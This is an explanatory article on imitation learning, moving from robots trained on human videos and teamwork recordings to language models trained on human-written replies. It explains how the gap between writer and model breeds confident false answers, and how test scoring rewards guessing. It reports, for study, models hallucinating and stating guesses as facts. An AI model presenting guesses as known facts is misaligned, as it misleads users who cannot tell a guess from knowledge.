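More data of any kind might have helped, but video is much quicker to collect. In the stacking task, a robot run took two minutes and a video took nine seconds. Going from ten robot runs to 20 took about 20 more minutes and raised the score from 0.15 to 0.35. The 100 videos took 15 minutes to collect, and the robot that also learned from them scored 0.70.

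Video can also teach robots to work together. For *EgoSwarm*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded about 50 hours of people cooperating on everyday and industrial jobs. Each person wore a headset with six cameras and a radio tag that measured the distance to the others. The researchers put the same headset on each robot so that people and robots would see the world in a similar way.

In this method, people act out all the team's roles at once. Unlike the people who trained the drilling robot, someone passing a shirt along responds to a real person, who may be slow, distracted or not ready. The recordings include waiting, interrupted handovers and recovery from mistakes, which a scripted partner would be unlikely to produce.

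A computer can combine the headset recordings from everyone in the room, but a robot at work has only the data from its own sensors and what the other robots send it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one model on the combined recordings. They then trained a second model to reproduce the first one's behavior from the information a single robot would have, and only this second model runs on the robots.

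Three robots then tried each of three jobs 30 times. They had to pass laundry along and put it in baskets, load a box onto a cart and move it, and position a long bundle of wires.

| Training data | Laundry | Box | Wires | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings only | 33.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 22.2% |
| Robot recordings and half of the human ones | 63.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Robot recordings and all of the human ones | 80.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 72.2% |

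The researchers kept the amount of robot data the same, so the improvement comes from the human recordings. The improvement was still growing when the recordings ran out. The table doesn't show that an hour of human teamwork is as good as an hour of robot teamwork, because nobody collected 50 extra hours of robot teamwork. That would have meant controlling several robots remotely at once, which is the expense the method is meant to avoid.

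The robots also benefited from other robots' experience, because Liu and colleagues started from an existing model called π0.5. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) explains that models in this family typically combine what a system has learned from images and text with recordings from many kinds of robot, so each laboratory doesn't have to start from nothing. This wasn't enough for teamwork, since the version that succeeded 22.2% of the time also started from π0.5.

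Some people now teach robots without knowing it. In *HumiMimic*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 1,200 online videos of two people interacting, such as by dancing, sparring or greeting each other, and worked out how a humanoid robot could take one person's place in each. These are own-role demonstrations, because the people in the videos were just living their lives and the engineers gave one person's role to a robot afterwards.

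When a robot's body differs from the person's, the result depends heavily on what the robot copies. A simple method scaled the person's pose to fit a robot called the Unitree R1, but the robot mostly failed to touch its partner where the person had. A robot's hand can be in the right place relative to its own shoulder and still miss its partner's hand. This method scored 14 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and unwanted contacts. Le and colleagues instead tried to preserve the distances and directions between the two bodies, with more weight on the parts that were close together, and their method scored 82. However, the measure counts anything within 20 centimeters as contact, and a handshake would fail at that distance.

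### What still depends on the robot

None of the systems that Liu and colleagues tested learned from people alone. The robots also needed recordings that linked their camera images to their own movements, plus some remote-controlled practice at each job. Zhang and colleagues had to add a sixth joint to the robot arm they bought, because with five it couldn't point its gripper in every direction a hand can.

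Domae and colleagues use the term "embodiment gap" for the work that remains before a shared model can run on a particular robot. They divide it into four stages:

1. Someone has to connect the model's plans to skills the robot has.
2. They have to match the model's commands to the robot's controls, since an instruction to move forward slightly can produce different movements on two arms.
3. The robot has to make contact with objects and apply the right force, which depends on its fingers and their material.
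4. It has to stop safely when something goes wrong, and then recover.

Even a simple instruction like "lift the cup" can require a new grasp if the next robot has a different number of fingers. If its arm is a different length, a recorded path may also extend beyond its reach or make it hit the table.

The researchers sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the stage where most of the work remained. They placed none in the fourth stage, which they take to mean that the people who build these models have not yet made safety and recovery a central aim, not that anyone has solved it. The sorting took some judgment. Three researchers did it independently and all agreed on only ten of the 21, though most disagreements were between neighboring stages.

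Published success rates leave out much of this work. Two robots might both succeed 72% of the time, even though one ran for a week without help and the other needed an engineer to realign its cameras every morning. Domae and colleagues want researchers to report how much new data they collected, how often they adjusted the setup and how often somebody had to stop the robot.

Robots trained this way still perform poorly on tasks they haven't practiced. Every model that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded less than 13% of the time when given only a video of a new task. Ten examples of a person and a robot doing the new task greatly improved the results, and they helped more when the model had already trained on more paired recordings. Ten examples aren't many, but someone has to get the robot to perform the task for each one.

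Some robots can't perform a movement however it is adapted. Le and colleagues also fitted their videos to a second humanoid, the HighTorque Mini-hi, which has broad shoulders and short arms. In simulation, the R1 could hug a person but the Mini-hi couldn't. A real R1 later hugged someone safely, although it was playing back a fixed movement and would not have adjusted if the person had stepped away.

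The average scores barely reflect this. The Mini-hi scored 78 for contact, close to the R1's 82, because hugs are only a small part of the collection. Someone who chose a robot by its average score could easily find out too late that it can't perform the one action they wanted. A feasibility check on each action would be more useful than an average over 1,200 videos.

If a robot's arms are too short to hug a person, training it on more videos of hugs won't help. An engineer could still have it copy the goal of the hug, perhaps by putting a hand on the person's shoulder. Whether that is an acceptable substitute depends on why the person wanted a hug, which a video of two people hugging doesn't show.

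## Writing the lines of an AI assistant

A language model can produce any sentence a person can type, so the embodiment gap hardly matters when people write an AI assistant's replies for it. But the writer and the model have different information, which causes problems. Someone who writes "The museum opened in 1921" may have looked up the date first. A model trained on that reply learns to state the date without learning to check it.

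The information gap is the difference between what the demonstrator knows and what the agent knows. Many researchers suspect it is one reason AI assistants confidently make false statements, an error known as hallucination.

### From scripts to model-written replies

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. It first learns to do this in pretraining, from an enormous collection of human writing. After pretraining alone, a model might follow a question with five more, as if completing a quiz, so developers have to show it how an assistant replies.

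In 2021, researchers at Anthropic wrote 14 conversations between a person and a polite, helpful AI and placed them ahead of whatever the user typed. The model carried on in the same style. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the replies the assistant should give. OpenAI then took its already trained GPT-3 model and trained it further on a smaller set of these demonstrations, covering about 13,000 prompts, a step called fine-tuning. This training is behavior cloning, where the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply.

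The contractors also ranked the model's own replies, and OpenAI trained the model to produce replies that people would rank highly. In this second step, called preference training, people judge the assistant's replies instead of writing them.

People have since shifted further from writing to judging and editing. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built its R1 model in 2025, it started with a few thousand worked examples that came largely from models and that people then edited. A later stage used about 600,000 model-generated reasoning examples. Companies also describe how their assistants should behave in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which people or other models can use to write and judge replies.

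Demonstrations are still used, though. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice, from robotics to language, as training first on demonstrations and then usually on rewards. For a language model, most of those demonstrations are pretraining text. People probably still write a small share of the assistant's replies in the training data, but the leading companies publish too little about their data for outsiders to know how much.

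Having a large model write replies for a smaller one doesn't remove the information gap, because the large model also has information that the smaller one lacks.

### Sounding sure without knowing

Suppose a user asks when a small-town museum opened. The people who write replies to such questions know the answer 90% of the time and state it plainly, and write "I don't know" the other 10% of the time. The model assigns a probability of 50% to 1921, 30% to 1931 and 20% to 1912.

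A model that has learned to predict the writers perfectly will then produce each reply x with probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

Here h is the information the writer had and the model lacks, P(h) is the probability the model assigns to each possible h, and P(x | h) is the probability that a writer with that information would give the reply x.

| Reply | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
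| "It opened in 1921" | 0.9 × 0.5 | 45% |
| "It opened in 1931" | 0.9 × 0.3 | 27% |
| "It opened in 1912" | 0.9 × 0.2 | 18% |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 × 1 | 10% |

This is the same as drawing a date at random according to the model's probabilities and then writing what a person would write if they knew it was correct. If the model's probabilities are reliable, it gives a correct date 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 34% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time. It expresses ignorance as often as the writers needed to, which is much less often than it should. The user can't tell from the reply whether the date is a guess, because the model words guesses and known facts the same way.

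The gap can affect what an assistant does as well as what it says. A writer who is good at mental arithmetic rarely reaches for a calculator. A model that copies this habit will rarely use one either when given the same problem, even if it is bad at arithmetic.

This worry dates back to at least 2021, judging by the history in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. If the training data include the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a model that already has this fact learns to answer correctly, but a model that lacks it learns to answer without having the facts. Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's replies would hallucinate more.

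### Treating a guess as evidence

A wrong guess can also mislead a model for the rest of its reply. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not on the tip, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

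When the model has to choose, it picks each box half the time, which is reasonable. But if it picks box 1 and then predicts what is inside, it gives a prize 100% probability, because box 1 held the prize every time the expert opened it. The correct probability is 50%, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, wasn't based on inside knowledge.

The model has calculated P(prize | box 1) when it should have calculated P(prize | do(box 1)), where "do" marks a choice the model made itself. The correct calculation averages over both places the prize could be, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. In general, a model can learn from the effects of its own actions, but it shouldn't treat the actions themselves as clues.

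In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and picks "Maxwell" at random. The guess becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and the model builds on it because people who name an author usually have grounds for doing so. Douglas and colleagues argue that training a larger model on more text of the same kind won't remove this error, because the text still won't contain the information the writers relied on.

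### When the model knows more than the writer

The model may also be able to answer questions that the writer can't. If the writer can answer 70 out of 100 medical questions and the model could answer 90, a model that copied the writer perfectly would get 70. And if the writer puts "I don't know" where the model could have answered correctly, the model may learn to withhold correct answers.

Copying several people is less limiting than copying one. If 70% of the writers answer a question correctly and the rest make different mistakes, a model that always gives the most common answer will be right. It can therefore outperform each of the writers, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

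A model can also underperform because it predicts how its demonstrators would continue. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. A player who starts with diamonds wins only by choosing diamonds all three times, while a player who starts with hearts wins half the time, whatever they choose next. The model learns from people who play at random. Only a quarter of those who start with diamonds go on to win, compared with half of those who start with hearts.

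Someone then asks the model to play like a winner. It starts with hearts two-thirds of the time, because two-thirds of the winners in its data did. If it started with diamonds, it would choose diamonds twice more and be certain to win. It usually avoids this best opening because the people it learned from couldn't reliably follow it with two more diamonds.

Preference training doesn't fully solve this problem, because it relies on people to recognize better answers. Schulman said in 2023 that it was already getting hard for the people who judge replies to keep up with the models. Rewards that don't depend on a person's opinion, such as those from a program that checks math answers, let a model outperform its demonstrators. Wagenmaker and colleagues say that training on rewards plays a critical part in reaching human or superhuman performance.

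### Playing an assistant that doesn't exist yet

The researchers who wrote Anthropic's 14 conversations in 2021 had no real example to draw on, because nobody had encountered the kind of AI assistant they were playing. "The void", a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, focuses on this problem. It argues that such scripts establish how the assistant talks but leave most of its character undefined, so a model trained to predict text has to fill in the rest from whatever it has read about similar characters, including robots in science fiction and, more recently, ChatGPT.

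A script for an AI assistant can't be judged on predictive accuracy, because there is no assistant for it to match until training creates one. Preference accuracy is easier to apply, but only to situations the writers considered. They may have had no view on how the assistant should react when a user threatens to replace it, but the model will still react in some way.

The essay offers an interpretation but no experiment. Researchers could test the interpretation by training copies of a model on the same replies with different background stories about the assistant, then comparing how the copies behave in situations the replies don't cover.

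### Training on facts the model lacks

Researchers have tested the argument about unknown facts more thoroughly. Gekhman and colleagues first tested which questions Google's PaLM 2-S model could already answer. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples as prompts. If none of the answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers and tested it on other questions. These are the results for three sets of equal size, when training stopped at the best moment and when it went on for 50 passes through the data:

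| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best moment | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best moment | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, so they did little harm if training stopped early. Once it had learned them, it gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before. In sets that mixed known and unknown facts, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional tenth of the set made up of unknown facts the model had learned. The damage also spread between subjects. For instance, training on unknown locations could produce false answers about who founded an organization.

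Later experiments suggest that the distribution of unknown facts matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a small model some of these facts first, so they could be sure which ones it had learned. When all the later training examples of one type, such as universities, were unknown, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Including a few known examples of the same type made the drop much smaller. A writer who covers one obscure subject in depth may therefore do more harm than one who scatters obscure facts across many subjects.

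All this seems to support Schulman's account, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found evidence for another cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. If the model were only learning to answer without knowing, both kinds should do similar damage.

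With a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points from its peak when the facts used realistic names, and by no more than 4 when they used codes. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names that were partly code. The model forgot more when its internal representation of a name was closer to that of real cities, with losses ranging from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for realistic names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently also makes the model more likely to place Milan there.

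This is good evidence that much of the damage in these experiments is forgetting. It is weaker evidence against the information gap, because the researchers measured whether models still answered questions they used to get right. In the museum example, the model never knew the answer, and the issue is whether it guesses or says it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues cite a more direct test of that by Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much as the writers of their training examples responded to questions about facts the models didn't know. If the writers answered those questions confidently, the model also answers unfamiliar questions confidently.

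### Other reasons for false answers

Models would make things up even if nobody had ever written a reply for them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining alone leads to errors, even on text without mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

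Some evidence from inside models suggests that the problem starts early. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that individual neurons whose activity predicts false answers already do so before a model has any training as an assistant, and that this training barely changes them. A later re-test, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons can predict errors but found none that did so across all three of its question sets. The exact neurons may therefore matter less than the first result suggested.

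The pretraining explanation partly overlaps with the behavior cloning one, however. The people who put birthdays online knew them, but the model learns to write such sentences without that knowledge. In that sense, pretraining is behavior cloning with an information gap on a huge scale. The assistant's training replies can then strengthen or weaken the habit.

Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

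Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers, proposes a different scoring rule in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses c points. If a model is right with probability p, guessing earns it p − (1 − p)c points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when p is above 50%, and with three points, when p is above 75%.

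An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how much the scoring rule can matter. They took a training set in which half of the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The resulting model declined to answer 41% of the test questions. Per 100 questions, the results at the best stopping point work out as follows:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a one-point penalty |
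|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43 | 57 | 0 | 43 | −14 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 | 36 | 14 |

A company that looked only at the usual score would choose the first model, although it gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

Some tests now measure guessing separately. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate" for each model. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Around September 2026, the lowest rate on the firm's list was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

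A model can get a low rate without knowing much, by declining almost every question it can't answer. The firm scores accuracy separately, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led that list with 67%. Models' makers may have used different training replies, rewards or instructions about when to decline, and nobody can tell from the published scores which of these explains why a model guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

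### Fitting the replies to the model

If the trouble comes from facts the model doesn't know, developers can check what it knows before they train it. They can then drop the unknown facts from the training data, which in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment barely reduced accuracy and removed most of the risk from training for too long. According to Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, the company took this approach, keeping the training replies in line with what the models had learned in pretraining. Developers can instead keep the questions about unknown facts and change the answers to "I don't know".

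Dang and colleagues found that the order of the training data matters too. Training on a small number of known facts near the end largely repaired the damage that unknown facts had done earlier.

The person writing a reply usually can't tell which facts the model has learned, so these checks need a computer. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to sort a single dataset, even though its questions had short answers. A long reply may contain 30 facts, of which the model has learned 26. The work also goes out of date, because "I don't know" may be the right reply for this year's model but too cautious for next year's.

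Schulman also pointed out that examples can teach a model how to express doubt, but not exactly when to. For that, he recommended training on rewards, so that the model learns from its own attempts which answers it tends to get right.

### Learning from the model's own replies

A model trained on its own output writes its own replies and learns from what follows. Douglas and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated rounds of this training remove both problems they describe. The model that opened box 1 without a tip finds a frog half the time and stops predicting a prize. In the card game, the model's odds of starting with diamonds double each time it retrains on its own games, raising the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5.

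On-policy distillation combines this with a teacher. The learner writes a reply, and at each step the teacher, usually another model, gives its own probabilities for the next word. Like DAgger, this provides guidance in the situations that the learner gets itself into. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, often measured as

Σ p(learner) × ln[p(learner) / p(teacher)]

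Suppose that after "The museum opened", the learner has a 60% chance of naming a year and a 40% chance of saying that it isn't sure when, while the teacher's chances are 20% and 80%. The difference is 0.6 × ln(3) + 0.4 × ln(0.5) = 0.38, and it falls to zero when the learner's chances match the teacher's.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the same model. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on new facts while keeping its predictions close to those of a copy saved early in training. The model trained on prepared answers, so this wasn't on-policy. It learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on old ones fell only about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with 15.

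Other versions give the teacher extra help, such as the correct solution, which brings back the information gap. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured the effect on a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They had it solve 100 math problems with and without a full solution in view. It used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" an average of 182.5 times per problem without the solution and 8.8 times with it.

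They then trained the model on 800 correct solutions of one kind or the other and gave it problems from AIME 2024, a difficult math competition:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Solutions written without help | 51.0% |
| Solutions written with the answer in view | 20.2% |

This comes close to isolating the information gap. The same model wrote both sets, every solution was correct, and the main difference in how it wrote them was what it could see. But the solutions written with help were about a sixth as long, so some of the harm may have come from learning to stop too soon.

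A better-informed teacher can also pass on more confidence than the learner's accuracy justifies. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models state how sure they were of each answer. After self-distillation with help, one model's accuracy on science questions rose from 31% to 49%, but its average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%.

The researchers conclude that the method makes overconfidence worse, but their figures are more mixed, because accuracy often rose faster than confidence. For this model, the gap between the two shrank from 59 to 48 percentage points, and it didn't grow in any of the main comparisons. The figures do show that after training, models were almost certain of everything, including their mistakes.

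One remedy for overconfidence is to copy the teacher's reasoning but not its confidence. The model tries each problem several times without help, and if it succeeds in five out of eight attempts, its confidence in the training reply is set to about 63%. On tasks that use software tools, this cut the model's overconfidence from 32 points to slightly below zero without lowering its accuracy. The method needs a way to check the answers, which is easier for a science quiz than for advice about a job offer.

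It isn't clear how much a well-informed teacher helps. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, re-tested two of the best-known methods and found that the reported gains often didn't carry over to new problems. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes results where giving the teacher extra information made reasoning models up to 17% worse but helped models that reply without a long chain of reasoning.

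The review suggests judging each piece of help by how much of the solution it gives away. A full solution is risky because the learner may memorize it. A note that the third step contains an error is safer, since the learner still has to find the correction with what it knows.
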